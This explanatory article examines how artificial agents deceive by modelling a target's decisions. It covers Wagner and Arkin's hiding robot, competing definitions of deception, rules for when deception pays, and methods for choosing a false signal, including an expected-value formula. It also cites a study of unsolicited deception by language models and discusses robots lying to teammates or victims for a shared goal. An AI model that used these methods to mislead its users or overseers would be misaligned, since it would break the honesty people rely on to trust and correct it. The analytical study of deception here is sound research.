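# How artificial agents deceive by modelling a target's decisions

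## What does it mean for a machine to deceive by modelling its target?

In model-based deception, an agent sends a false or misleading signal after predicting how someone else will respond to it. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. Economists, philosophers, biologists and roboticists have studied parts of the subject, and they disagree about what counts as deception.

In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin imagined a valuable robot on a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot can hide in a left, centre or right corridor, and the soldier looking for it can search only one. The robot leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre corridor but hides in the left one. The soldier sees the tracks, concludes that the robot went to the centre, and searches there.

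The robot is the deceiver, the agent that sends a false or misleading signal for its own or its operator's ends. The soldier is the target (Wagner and Arkin say "mark"). The tracks are the signal, a term that covers anything the target can observe and draw conclusions from, such as words, sounds, movements or rewards. The signal acts on the soldier's beliefs, meaning how likely the soldier takes each possibility to be. To get from beliefs to behaviour the robot also needs the payoffs, numbers that stand for how good or bad each result is for each party. An outcome matrix lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. Here it is for the three corridors, with the arbitrary values of 10 and −10 that Wagner and Arkin used and the soldier's payoff first:

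| | Robot hides left | Robot hides centre | Robot hides right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier searches left | 10, −10 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Soldier searches centre | −10, 10 | 10, −10 | −10, 10 |
| Soldier searches right | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 10, −10 |

The robot knows which column applies and the soldier does not. Without evidence, each corridor has one chance in three, so any search has an expected payoff of (1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 10), about −3.3. If the tracks raise the soldier's confidence in the centre corridor to 90 percent and leave 5 percent for each of the others, searching the centre has an expected payoff of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8, and searching the left has one of −9. The soldier searches the centre and loses 10, though the choice was sensible given the soldier's belief. The robot left the real payoffs alone and changed only the matrix that the soldier believes in, which Wagner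 and Arkin call the induced matrix.

To pick those tracks, the robot needs a model of the target, which represents what the soldier can do, perceives, believes and wants, so that it can predict the soldier's choice. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the general ability to represent another's beliefs and desires and to use them to predict or influence behaviour. Wagner and Arkin's central thesis is that deception works only if the deceiver has specific knowledge of its target, though that knowledge need not be explicit. Colour camouflage, for instance, does not work against a searcher that sees in infrared. The soldier in the story is also a face-value target, one that treats signals as honest evidence without asking why anyone sent them.

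Wagner and Arkin built a small physical version with two wheeled robots, three hiding places, and coloured markers standing along the paths. The hider set off towards one hiding place, knocked over the markers that a trip there would usually knock over, and then turned off to another. The seeker had learned from ten trips of its own to each place which pattern of fallen and standing markers to expect, and it searched the place that matched the pattern it saw. The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials, the 75 percent reported in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior* (2010). A seeker guessing at random would miss the hider two times in three anyway, so that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The breakdown of the trials is better evidence. All 5 failures came from the 7 trials in which the hider produced the wrong pattern. In the other 13, the seeker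 went to the wrong place every time, which a guessing seeker would do in about one of every 200 runs of 13 trials.

### From false signal to changed action

Wagner and Arkin took their definition of deception from the psychologists Bond and Robinson, who in 1988 described it as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Five steps follow from it:

1. The deceiver selects a false signal.
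2. The deceiver sends it.
3. The target receives it.
4. The target interprets it.
5. The interpretation influences which action the target takes.

The deceiver controls only the first two steps and has to predict the rest. A soldier who arrives after dark won't see the tracks, one who thinks yesterday's patrol left them will draw a different conclusion, and one with orders to search the left corridor will go left regardless. The target must also receive the signal before choosing. In the physical trials, the problem was at the second step, where the hider sometimes failed to produce the pattern it had selected.

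The same five steps describe a grasshopper whose colour and shape resemble rock and moss. Its biology produces the colours, and a predator sees them, takes them to mean that no grasshopper is there, and does not attack. But the grasshopper has no explicit model of the predator, and whether it deceives at all depends on the definition of deception.

### Three definitions and four cases

Bond and Robinson's definition is the broadest, since it covers unconscious and unintentional acts. The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel, in the working paper *Towards a theory of deception*, require the deceiver to choose actions "to induce erroneous inferences so as to take advantage of them". Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, require the deceiver to intend to make the target believe something the deceiver believes is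 false, in order to achieve some further goal.

All three count the hiding robot's tracks as deception, if we are willing to attribute intentions to a robot, but they differ on less clear cases.

| Case | False communication that tends to benefit the sender | Action chosen to exploit mistaken inferences | Intention to cause a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper's camouflage | Yes | No | No |
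| Honest mistake | Only if such mistakes tend to pay | No | No |
| Bluff in poker | Yes | Yes, if the opponent's inference counts as mistaken | Yes |
| True statement chosen to mislead | Yes, if "false" applies to what it conveys | Yes | Yes |

Honest mistakes are an awkward case for Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. A salesman who sincerely overrates his product, and sells more of it as a result, sends a false communication that tends to benefit him, so the definition puts him in the same class as a swindler. That may suit a biologist, who wants to know what a signal does for its sender, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the sender works.

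At the other extreme, Sarkadi and colleagues also require the deceiver to have a theory of the target's mind. Without one, they don't count the outcome as deception even if the target ends up with a false belief, because a random act might have produced it. Yet Sarkadi also writes of "unintended deception", in which an agent's words mislead without any attempt to deceive, in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2020). Strongly sceptical agents turned out to be prone to being misled this way, because one that distrusts a truthful speaker may come to believe the opposite of the truth. By Sarkadi's own definition, this is not deception. The term describes only what happened to the target, regardless of what the speaker was trying to do.

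Poker makes it harder to say what counts as a mistaken inference. A good player knows that some large bets come from weak hands but will still sometimes fold to one. The player's belief can be exactly right on average but wrong about that hand. In *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) attribute the error to the target's coarse knowledge, meaning that the target knows how opponents behave on average across a group of situations but cannot tell those situations apart.

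In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) works through their example. Two players play each other twice, and whatever the first wins, the second loses. The first player chooses up or down, and the second chooses A or B. If the first player chooses up, the second loses 5 with A and 3 with B. If the first player chooses down, the second loses 0 with A and 7 with B. Half of all first players are simple types who always play up. The rest are calculating types who play up in the first round and down in the second. The second player knows only that calculating types play up half the time, not in which round.

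After seeing up in the first round, the second player uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, and calculates a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two in three, that the opponent is simple. The correct probability is one in two, because both types open with up. The second player now expects up again with probability 5/6. This is above 7/9, the threshold beyond which B is the better reply, so the second player chooses B, the calculating opponent plays down, and the loss is 7. Had the second player stayed at one in two, the expected probability of up would have been 3/4, A would have been the better reply, and there would have been no loss.

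Sobel's own definition does not require the target to reason badly. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the target closer to the truth. Formally, write μ(m) for the target's belief after message m. Then m is deceptive if there is an alternative n, which gives the true state some probability, such that

μ(m) = p·μ(n) + (1 − p)·ρ, with p less than 1,

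where ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In the corridor story, leaving no tracks gives the soldier equal odds on each corridor. The belief after the false tracks (5, 90 and 5 percent) equals 0.15 times those equal odds plus 0.85 times certainty about the centre, so the tracks are deceptive. By this test a bluff can deceive a fully rational opponent who knows how often the other player bluffs. This seems the better account of poker, though it has a cost: the definition mentions neither the sender's gain nor the target's loss, and Sobel has to introduce separate terms for both.

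The remaining question is whether deception requires intention, which is hard to attribute to machines. The hiding robot worked from a table of payoffs and a network of probabilities, and one can explain everything it did without supposing that it wanted anything. *Functional analysis of human deception* drops the requirement even for people, holding that someone deceives if and only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, whatever they intend. Thormann (2026), in *Defining strategic deception*, starts from the dispute over whether language models have beliefs and intentions. In a conference talk, Thormann (2026) keeps the structure of the intentional definition but replaces its mental states with less demanding ones, "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which need not involve consciousness or planning. A system then deceives strategically if it g-believes that a claim is false, g-desires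 that someone else g-believe it, and acts as it does because it g-believes the act will bring this about. The hiding robot plausibly qualifies, since it stores its real destination, predicts the seeker's guess, and selects a pattern of markers because of that prediction. Showing that a language model meets the definition requires different kinds of tests.

### Lies, selected truths and other influence

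Deceiving differs from lying. On the most common definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so nobody can lie by omission. The hiding robot does not lie, because mud on a floor is not a statement. Sobel adds that lying requires only a language with accepted meanings, whereas deceiving requires a model of how the audience will respond. For example, a seller's inflated praise is a lie, but it deceives no one if every buyer discounts it.

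Selected truths can mislead just as well as lies. This is called paltering, and is the subject of Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Paltering* (2009). A sentry on the robot's side might truthfully tell the soldier that he saw the robot heading for the centre corridor, but not mention that it turned back. The sentry has to know more about the soldier than a liar would, because the soldier must draw the false conclusion himself.

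Influencing someone's choice does not always require giving them a false belief. If the robot's operator paid the soldier to guard the centre corridor, the soldier's choice would change, but all his beliefs could still be true. Well-timed rewards can also build a habit without misinforming anyone. Some experiments report a steering rate, the share of a person's choices that fall on the option the deceiver wants. A high steering rate shows influence, but whether it also shows deception depends on what the person came to believe.

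Honest persuasion also changes what people do. Sobel calls a message persuasive if it leads the receiver to act differently than prior information alone would suggest, whether or not it brings the receiver closer to the truth. A buyer who is told about two of a car's three defects knows more than before, but by Sobel's definition of deception, the seller still deceives the buyer if full disclosure was possible. The seller would not count as deceptive under a standard that compared the buyer's new belief with the old one. Sobel rejects that standard partly because it could classify a sender as deceptive even when the message had no effect on the receiver's beliefs.

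### Where the idea came from

The economic strand starts with Michael Spence's 1973 work on job-market signalling, in which workers buy education to show employers an ability that employers cannot see. If workers of different ability choose different amounts of schooling, the employer learns each worker's ability and, as Sobel points out, nobody is deceived. Vincent Crawford and Sobel later studied "cheap talk", messages that are free to send. In their model, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's does not always reveal the whole truth, but may truthfully report a range. Receivers in these models understand the sender's strategy, an assumption that Ettinger and Jehiel weakened.

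Mitchell and Thompson's *Deception* collects cases of deception in animals, from the deceptive signals of fireflies to the false alarm calls of birds and foxes. Primatologists have treated deception as a possible sign of theory of mind, but it is not a reliable sign in machines. Wagner and Arkin describe a 2007 experiment in which Dario Floreano and colleagues let robots' signals evolve over many generations. When the robots in a colony were genetically dissimilar and selection acted on individuals, they came to signal that they were near food when they were not, and this deception required little or no planning.

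Wagner and Arkin combined these ideas, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Their 2009 conference paper gave a robot a test for whether a situation warrants deception, and their 2011 article added a procedure that uses a model of the target to choose the signal. They specified most of that model by hand: the corridors, the payoffs, and the kinds of evidence a seeker might use. Later researchers used learned behaviour models, which are statistical models fitted to records of people's past choices.

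## When does an agent gain by deceiving?

The robot in the corridor story has to judge whether deception is worthwhile, because laying a false trail takes time and may give it away. Wagner and Arkin derived two conditions for deceiving from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. First, the deceiver can benefit only if its payoff depends on what the target does. A robot that loses nothing when soldiers find it has no reason to mislead them. Second, the two parties' interests have to conflict, because if they agreed, a true message could be expected to help both.

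The argument for dependence is hard to fault, but the argument for conflict relies on a true message being available and working as well as a false one, which is not always the case.

### Scoring dependence and conflict

To let a robot check the conditions for itself, Wagner and Arkin needed numbers. They took them from interdependence theory, in which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut classified situations by how far each person's payoffs depend on the other's choices. The procedure appears in an earlier article by Wagner and Arkin (2008), *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*. It starts from an outcome matrix with two actions for each party, and it yields three numbers per party:

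- **Own control (B)** is the change in the party's average payoff when it switches its own action.
- **Partner control (P)** is the change in that average when the other party switches.
- **Joint control (J)** is the party's average payoff when the two choices match, minus its average when they differ.

The interdependence score uses the deceiver's three numbers:

interdependence = (P² + J²) / (B² + P² + J²)

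A score of 0 means that the deceiver's payoff depends only on its own choice. A score of 1 means that its own choice makes no difference on average, and the payoff depends entirely on what the target does or on how the two choices combine.

The correspondence score measures whether what is good for one party is good for the other. With d for the deceiver and t for the target,

correspondence = 2(B_d·P_t + P_d·B_t + J_d·J_t) / (B_d² + P_d² + J_d² + B_t² + P_t² + J_t²)

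The score runs from −1 for complete conflict to 1 for complete agreement. In the first product, B_d is the effect of the deceiver's choice on the deceiver, and P_t is its effect on the target. The score falls if one is positive and the other negative, as when the deceiver helps itself by hurting the target.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Wagner and Arkin's version, each gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 12. The deceiver averages 4 by cooperating and 8 by defecting, so B is −4. It averages 10 when the target cooperates and 2 when the target defects, so P is 8. It averages 6 whether the choices match or differ, so J is 0. Interdependence is therefore 64/80, or 0.8. The target's B, P and J are the same, so correspondence is 2(−32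 − 32 + 0)/160, or −0.8.

By Wagner and Arkin's rule, a situation warrants deception if interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33. "Warrants" means that deception is likely to benefit the deceiver, not that it is morally acceptable. The theory does not fix the two thresholds, which they describe as constants to set for each application. A hide-and-seek game with two corridors meets both conditions, with the highest possible interdependence (1) and the lowest possible correspondence (−1).

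### Five situations

Wagner and Arkin applied the rule to five standard situations. The table gives the deceiver's payoffs, and the target's are the same with the roles swapped. In chicken, "cooperate" means the safe action and "defect" means the risky one.

| Situation | Both cooperate | Only deceiver defects | Only target defects | Both defect | Interdependence | Correspondence | Listed verdict |
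|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competition | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

The verdicts mostly fit common sense, since poker players bluff and teammates seldom deceive each other. Wagner and Arkin call this preliminary evidence that the rule picks out the situations in which people deceive, and say that psychological studies would be needed to confirm it. The five situations are also an easy test of the rule. All of them exceed the interdependence threshold, so they cannot show whether 0.49 is a sensible value, and any correspondence threshold between −0.8 and 0.2 would give the same verdicts.

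Wagner and Arkin write that cooperation fails both tests, with interdependence below 0.49, but they list its interdependence as 0.5, so only the correspondence test rules it out. The wording is probably left over from an earlier threshold of 0.66. Cooperation would fail that threshold, but so would competition, which also scores 0.5 and is meant to pass.

The other, more serious flaw is that trust and chicken have identical scores but different verdicts. The rule as written excludes both. Wagner and Arkin explain that chicken is a borderline case, in which deception is warranted if the risky action is worth enough more than the safe one. That is true of some games of chicken. With payoffs of 8, 15, 1 and 0, for example, correspondence would be −0.34, just past the threshold. But the matrix they list is far from the threshold. With the other three payoffs unchanged, the 12 would have to rise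 to about 135 to reach it.

Trust and chicken have identical scores because the formulas either square joint control (J) or multiply it by the other party's J, which removes the sign in these symmetric games. J is 4 in trust, where the parties do better by matching, and −4 in chicken, where they do better by differing.

The difference matters to a would-be deceiver, though. In trust, an honest promise to cooperate, if believed, already brings the highest payoff, 12. In chicken, a driver who pretends that his brakes have failed can make the other driver swerve. He then gets 12 instead of the 8 he would get if both swerved, and the other driver gets 4. The lie benefits him even though correspondence is positive, because the score averages the drivers' conflict over who swerves with their shared interest in not crashing. Wagner and Arkin were right to hesitate over chicken, but their scores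 don't justify that hesitation.

Competition and the prisoner's dilemma both meet Wagner and Arkin's conditions, but in both the target does better by defecting whatever the deceiver does, so a false promise to cooperate gives a self-interested target no reason to change its mind. The deceiver would have to mislead it about the payoffs, perhaps by making it believe that someone will punish defectors. Deception is easier in hide-and-seek because the best place to search depends on where the robot is. Wagner and Arkin therefore call their conditions necessary but not sufficient, because the deceiver also needs a signal that will change the target's choice in the deceiver's favour.

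*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a narrower test, based on the payoff from a particular lie. Language models play two-player, two-action games with an added channel for messages. A model that misstates its intended action counts as deceptive only if it stood to gain more points by doing so.

### What successful deception is worth

To estimate how much an agent gains by deceiving, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 two-by-two matrices with random payoffs and had two simulated agents play each one. Each agent picked the action it expected to give it the highest payoff. In the control condition, neither agent deceived. In the other two conditions, one agent checked every matrix against the rule. If the matrix qualified, this agent chose its own action from the true matrix and gave the other agent, the target, an induced matrix to choose from. The target acted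 on the induced matrix every time in one condition and 80 percent of the time in the other.

The conditions held in 191 of the 1,000 matrices (19.1 percent). The deceiver earned significantly more than in the control condition at success rates of both 100 percent and 80 percent. The agents behaved identically in the other 809 matrices, so the whole gain came from those 191.

The result for 80 percent success is less impressive than it seems, because the deceiver lost nothing when it failed. The target then chose from the true matrix, as it would have done without any attempt to deceive it. An agent that risks nothing by trying to deceive should expect to gain on average, even if it often fails.

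Wagner and Arkin gave the target the induced matrix directly, so the deceiver did not have to find a signal that the target might miss, misread or doubt. The simulation therefore measures how much a deceiver gains once the target believes the deception, not whether a robot can create that belief. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that they assumed the ability to deceive.

The experiment also does not show that the rule picks the right situations. Showing that would have required another condition in which the agent also deceived in the 809 matrices that failed the test, to see whether it gained there too. The 19.1 percent figure depends on the thresholds and on how the random payoffs were drawn, so it can't be used to estimate how often an agent would gain by deceiving in real life.

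Outside such a simulation, an agent can lose by being caught. Wagner (2016), in *Lies and Deception*, had a robot look at a playing card, let a person guess its colour, and then announce whether the guess was right. In one version, the person always guessed correctly but could challenge the announcement. The robot lost 10 points for telling the truth and gained 10 for an unchallenged lie. Judging by the reported totals, it lost 30 for a challenged lie. If p is the chance of a challenge, a lie has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p. This is better than the −10 for honesty only if p is below one half. The 2011 rule does not include p, so it gives the same result for any two targets with the same payoffs, however often each challenges the agent.

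### Is conflict necessary?

A simpler version of the card game, without challenges, suggests that an agent can gain by lying even when its interests don't conflict with the target's. The robot and the person each won 10 points if the person believed the guess was right and lost 10 otherwise, so their interests matched. Over 20 rounds, with a coin flip deciding each guess, the robot told the truth whenever the guess was right and lied whenever it was wrong. It did this whether Wagner had set it to favour its own payoff or the person's. When he changed the payoffs so that the robot gained from the person's disappointment, a self-interested robot did the opposite, lying about every correct guess and telling the truth about every wrong one.

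Wagner does not treat this as a counterexample, because he defines a deceptive lie as one that benefits the liar at a cost to the target. He classes lies that help the target at the liar's expense as "prosocial" rather than deceptive, and he places polite lies, which benefit both sides, in cooperative situations. Deception therefore requires conflict only by his definition. Under Bond and Robinson's definition, a polite lie is deceptive because it is false and benefits the speaker, even without conflict.

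The card game is slightly artificial because the points depended on what the person believed, and no true message could have turned a wrong guess into a right one. In a harder test, both parties want the same result in the world, but the target is mistaken about how to get it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. The first doesn't know where the second will go next. By falsely reporting that one area is already clear, the first can steer the second to the right-hand side of the building and search the upper half alone. Later the second, whose map predates the earthquake, asks why the first is taking a roundabout route. The full answer involves rubble in several places, but the first could explain the route more quickly by falsely saying that one door is blocked.

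Suppose the team gets 10 if the two search different halves of the building and 0 if they search the same half. Correspondence is then exactly 1, as it always is when two parties' payoffs are identical, so the rule would never recommend deception. But if the teammate is about to enter the half that the sender is heading for, a false "all clear" for that half raises both payoffs from 0 to 10. An honest "I'm taking this half, you take the other" would do the same if there were time to send it and the teammate agreed. Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider the lie because communication is often limited in such emergencies, and the lie avoids a negotiation.

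A true message may also fail because the target can't or won't take it in. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a rescue robot might have to deceive a panicking victim to get cooperation. Suppose the victim can leave by the stairs, which are safe, or by a corridor, which is blocked, and that both the victim and the robot get 10 if the victim takes the stairs and 0 otherwise. Both payoffs depend directly only on the victim's choice, so the interdependence score is 1. Correspondence is also 1. But if the victim is convinced that the corridor is worth 10 and the stairs 0, and we calculate correspondence from the payoffs the victim believes in, it drops to −1. The same situation then meets both of Wagner and Arkin's conditions.

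Whether deception requires a conflict of interest depends on whose view of the payoffs is used in the calculation. Wagner and Arkin's rule uses the true payoff matrix, and by that measure conflict is not necessary. The deceiver and the target must still disagree about the next step, since a target that is already going to take the stairs needs no persuading. There must also be a reason why telling the truth would not settle the disagreement as well or as easily.

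A lie told for a shared goal helps only if the deceiver is right about how to achieve that goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a robot with better sensors may be confident that it knows more than its human teammates, but its lie could still have harmful consequences it did not foresee. Teammates may then judge it more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake. There is little evidence on how often such lies work. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people whether the behaviour in their scenarios was acceptable, not whether it would work, and told them in the questions that the lies achieved their purpose.

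## How does the agent choose a false signal?

In Wagner and Arkin's procedure, a robot that has judged deception likely to benefit it first finds which of the target's choices would hurt the robot most. It then makes up a set of payoffs that would put the target off that choice, and looks for a signal that would make the target believe the real payoffs are close to these.

The procedure involves four outcome matrices, and Wagner and Arkin use the name "induced matrix" for more than one of them. They are easier to follow with separate names:

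- The **true matrix** holds the real payoffs, given where the robot hides.
- The **desired matrix** holds the payoffs that the robot would like the target to believe in.
- The **predicted matrix** is the robot's forecast of what the target will believe after a particular signal.
- The **induced matrix** is what the target does come to believe.

The target chooses from the induced matrix, which the robot never sees. The robot can only compare the matrices it predicts with the desired one, and it cannot check whether its predictions are right.

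### Building the desired matrix

If the robot's situation passes the test for dependence and conflict, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the target's action that gives the deceiver its lowest payoff.
2. Subtract a constant, k₁, from the target's payoffs for that action.
3. Add a second constant, k₂, to the target's payoffs for every other action. The result is the desired matrix.
4. For each available signal, predict how it would change the target's beliefs, and calculate the predicted matrix.
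5. Keep the signal whose predicted matrix is closest to the desired one.
6. Send that signal, and choose an action from the true matrix.

Take a building with only two corridors, left and right, and the same payoffs as before, and suppose the robot hides in the left one. The action that hurts the robot most is a search of the left corridor, so the robot lowers the soldier's payoffs for searching left and raises those for searching right. With both constants set to 20, the soldier's payoffs change like this:

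| | Robot hides left (true) | Robot hides right |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier searches left | 10 becomes −10 | −10 becomes −30 |
| Soldier searches right | −10 becomes 10 | 10 becomes 30 |

Only the first column matters, because the robot is actually on the left. The payoffs in that column have changed from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10, which are the payoffs a soldier would expect if he were certain the robot was on the right.

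The constants have to be large enough to reverse the soldier's preference. Searching left is really worth 20 more than searching right, so k₁ and k₂ must add up to more than 20. If both were 10, the two searches would each appear to be worth 0 and the soldier would have no reason to prefer either. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a robot could take the constants from experience with similar situations, from its own motivations or from the true matrix. They warn that large values can produce a desired matrix that no available signal will bring about.

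The robot can't produce the second column's payoffs of −30 and 30 with muddy tracks, because tracks can only change where the soldier thinks the robot is, not how much he thinks finding it is worth. With three corridors, it can't produce the first column either. If the robot hides on the left, the desired payoffs in that column are −10 for searching left and 10 for searching either of the other two. A soldier who gives a corridor probability p of containing the robot expects 20p − 10 from searching it, which is positive only when p is above one half. Two corridors can't both have a probability above one half, so no evidence about the robot's position will make both searches look profitable. The robot therefore has to settle for the nearest matrix it can produce, so it matters how it measures nearness.

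### Predicting the effect of a signal

To predict how a signal will affect the soldier's belief, the robot uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things cause which, with probabilities attached. In the hide-and-seek example, the robot's hidden position has three observable effects: a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks. Each can point to the left, centre or right corridor. The robot assumes the soldier understands these causes the same way it does, enters the fake evidence into the network, and calculates the soldier's resulting belief with a standard method called the junction tree algorithm.

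Wagner and Arkin work through a case in which heat, sound and tracks all point to the right-hand corridor. The resulting belief is 0.931 for that corridor and 0.0345 for each of the other two. Bayes's rule gives these values, 27/29 and 1/29, if the soldier starts with no preference and each piece of evidence is three times as likely when the robot is in the corridor it points to as when the robot is in either of the others. Together, the three pieces then favour the right-hand corridor over each of the others by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, to 1.

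The robot then multiplies each of the soldier's payoffs by the probability that the soldier now gives to that position. For a robot that is really on the left, the predicted matrix looks like this, with the probabilities in the column headings:

| | Left (0.0345) | Centre (0.0345) | Right (0.931) | Expected payoff | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | 0.34 | −0.34 | −9.31 | −9.31 | −3.10 |
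| Search centre | −0.34 | 0.34 | −9.31 | −9.31 | −3.10 |
| Search right | −0.34 | −0.34 | 9.31 | 8.62 | 2.87 |

Searching right is worth about 8.6 to the soldier and searching left about −9.3, so he searches right and the robot is safe.

In the physical trials, the robots learned their probabilities from practice trips instead of being given them. From its own records, the hider could work out, for example, that a fallen red marker beside standing blue and green ones points to the centre. Wagner and Arkin report that the hider calculated probabilities of 0.94 for the centre, 0.06 for the left and 0 for the right. If the markers fall independently and the three places start out equally likely, those figures follow from the seeker's records, while the hider's give about 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06. The slip is harmless here because the centre is the most likely place either way, but it shows that the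 hider had to treat its own experience with the markers as a substitute for the seeker's.

### Measuring which matrix is closest

Wagner and Arkin first compared matrices using Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding payoffs. They found it unsatisfactory because it weights every cell equally, whether or not a change in that cell would affect what the target does.

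An invented example shows how badly the choice of signal can go wrong. The robot hides on the left and wants the soldier to search right. Each pair of numbers gives the soldier's probability-weighted payoffs if the robot is on the left and if it is on the right.

| | Desired | After signal A | After signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −5, 5 |
| Search right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 6, −4 |
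| Plain distance from desired | | 2 | 10 |
| Row averages (left, right) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Distance between row averages | | 1.4 | 0 |
| Soldier's choice | Right | Left | Right |

Signal A is five times closer to the desired matrix by plain distance, but it sends the soldier to the robot. Signal B changes the individual cells a lot, but the changes cancel within each row, so the soldier still has the preference the robot wants.

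Wagner and Arkin therefore average each row, which reduces the matrix to one number for each of the target's actions, and measure the distance between those averages. This works better because the payoffs in a predicted matrix already include the probabilities. The sum of a row is the expected payoff of that action, and the average is that sum divided by the number of positions. In the three-corridor table, an expected payoff of 8.62 divided by 3 gives an average of 2.87. Since the divisor is the same for every row, the action with the highest average is also the one the target will choose.

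Using row averages still only partly solves the problem. Suppose the desired averages are 0 for searching left and 1 for searching right, as before. One signal produces averages of 0.6 and 0.5, at a distance of about 0.8 from the desired ones, and the soldier searches left and finds the robot. Another produces −5 and 5, at a distance of 6.4, and the soldier searches right with great confidence. The procedure picks the first signal because its averages are closer to the desired ones, and it penalises the second for favouring the right by more than the robot specified.

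The published procedure also describes the choice of signal in three different ways. The pseudocode replaces the stored signal whenever a predicted matrix is "approximately equal" to the desired one, so taken literally it returns the last signal that passes this test. The accompanying text instead describes a search for the closest match, and a comment a few lines later describes the chosen signal as the one "resulting in maximum outcome". The last description is the best of the three and leads to a simpler method.

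### The general problem

A signal can affect the deceiver in only two ways: through what the target does after receiving it, and through what it costs to send. The robot can calculate both directly. For each signal s, let P(a | s) be the predicted probability that the target takes action a after receiving s, let U(a) be the deceiver's payoff if it does, and let c(s) be the cost of the signal. Then

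value of s = Σₐ P(a | s) · U(a) − c(s)

and the deceiver should send the signal with the highest value. If it has not yet chosen where to hide, it can calculate the value of every combination of signal and hiding place and choose the two together.

The desired matrix does not appear in this formula and isn't needed. Two signals that lead to the same probabilities for the target's actions are equally good apart from their cost, even if they make the target believe in very different matrices. Comparing each signal's matrix with the desired one therefore can't improve the robot's choice, and it makes the choice worse whenever the closest matrix doesn't belong to the signal with the highest value.

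The three-corridor building shows the difference when signals reduce the robot's reward. Suppose the robot hides on the left and can place up to three diversions (heat, sound and tracks) in the right corridor, losing 1 for each. A soldier with no evidence picks a corridor at random, which gives the robot an expected reward of 3.3. If he notices even one diversion, the probability he assigns to the robot being in the right corridor rises to 0.6, and he searches there. The last column is for a soldier with a 50% chance of noticing each diversion.

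| Diversions pointing right | Distance to desired matrix | Value if he notices all | Value if he may miss some |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 32.6 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 31.8 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The distances use row averages and shifts of 20. By that measure, the robot should place all three diversions whether the soldier is observant or may miss some, because each one brings the predicted matrix a little closer to the desired one. By expected payoff, one diversion is best against the observant soldier and two are best against the other. Extra evidence is useful when it makes the target more likely to act as the robot wants, but not when it only makes him more certain of something he would have acted on anyway.

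The desired matrix may still help a designer who has no list of signals yet, because the designer can write down what the target would have to believe and then invent evidence for it. It isn't needed for a margin of safety, though. A signal that reverses the target's preference by a wide margin will survive small errors in the robot's model, but the formula can also account for those errors by lowering the predicted probability that a weak signal will work.

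The formula also partly replaces the earlier test for dependence and conflict. If the list of signals includes true ones and the option of sending nothing, the agent decides whether to deceive and how in a single search. Oey, Schachner and Vul take this approach in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (2022), a psychological study of lying. In their model, a sender who knows the true state of the world calculates the expected value of every possible report, honest or false, from the reward it would bring and the chance that the receiver will call it a lie. The model has no desired matrix and no separate test of whether the situation warrants deception. Unlike the formula above, it also has no separate cost of sending. The sender chooses better reports more often instead of always choosing the best one, which makes the model more realistic as an account of people.

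Research on deceptive route planning has made a similar shift. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) studies an agent travelling to a secret goal while an observer tries to guess the goal and interfere. It scores each belief the observer might hold by the expected cost to the agent of the resulting interference. An observer can be quite wrong about the goal and still block the right road, and under this score such a mistake has no value to the agent.

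### What a signal costs

A deceiver can also cap its total costs instead of subtracting them. In *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025), the robot is the target rather than the deceiver, and an attacker alters its sensors to lead it to a decoy while keeping the total cost of the alterations within a fixed budget. This suits an attacker who can tamper with only a few sensors. If the deceiver can always do more by accepting a higher cost, subtraction is more suitable.

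Teo, Wu and colleagues, in *Leave a trace*, studied the trade-off with people. A character takes a snack from a shared fridge and will drop crumbs somewhere on the way back to their room. A detective who later finds the crumbs has to decide which of two flatmates took it. The thief can shift suspicion by walking back past the other flatmate's room, but that takes longer. Their model gives each path p a cost of

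w · length(p) + (1 − w) · accusation(p)

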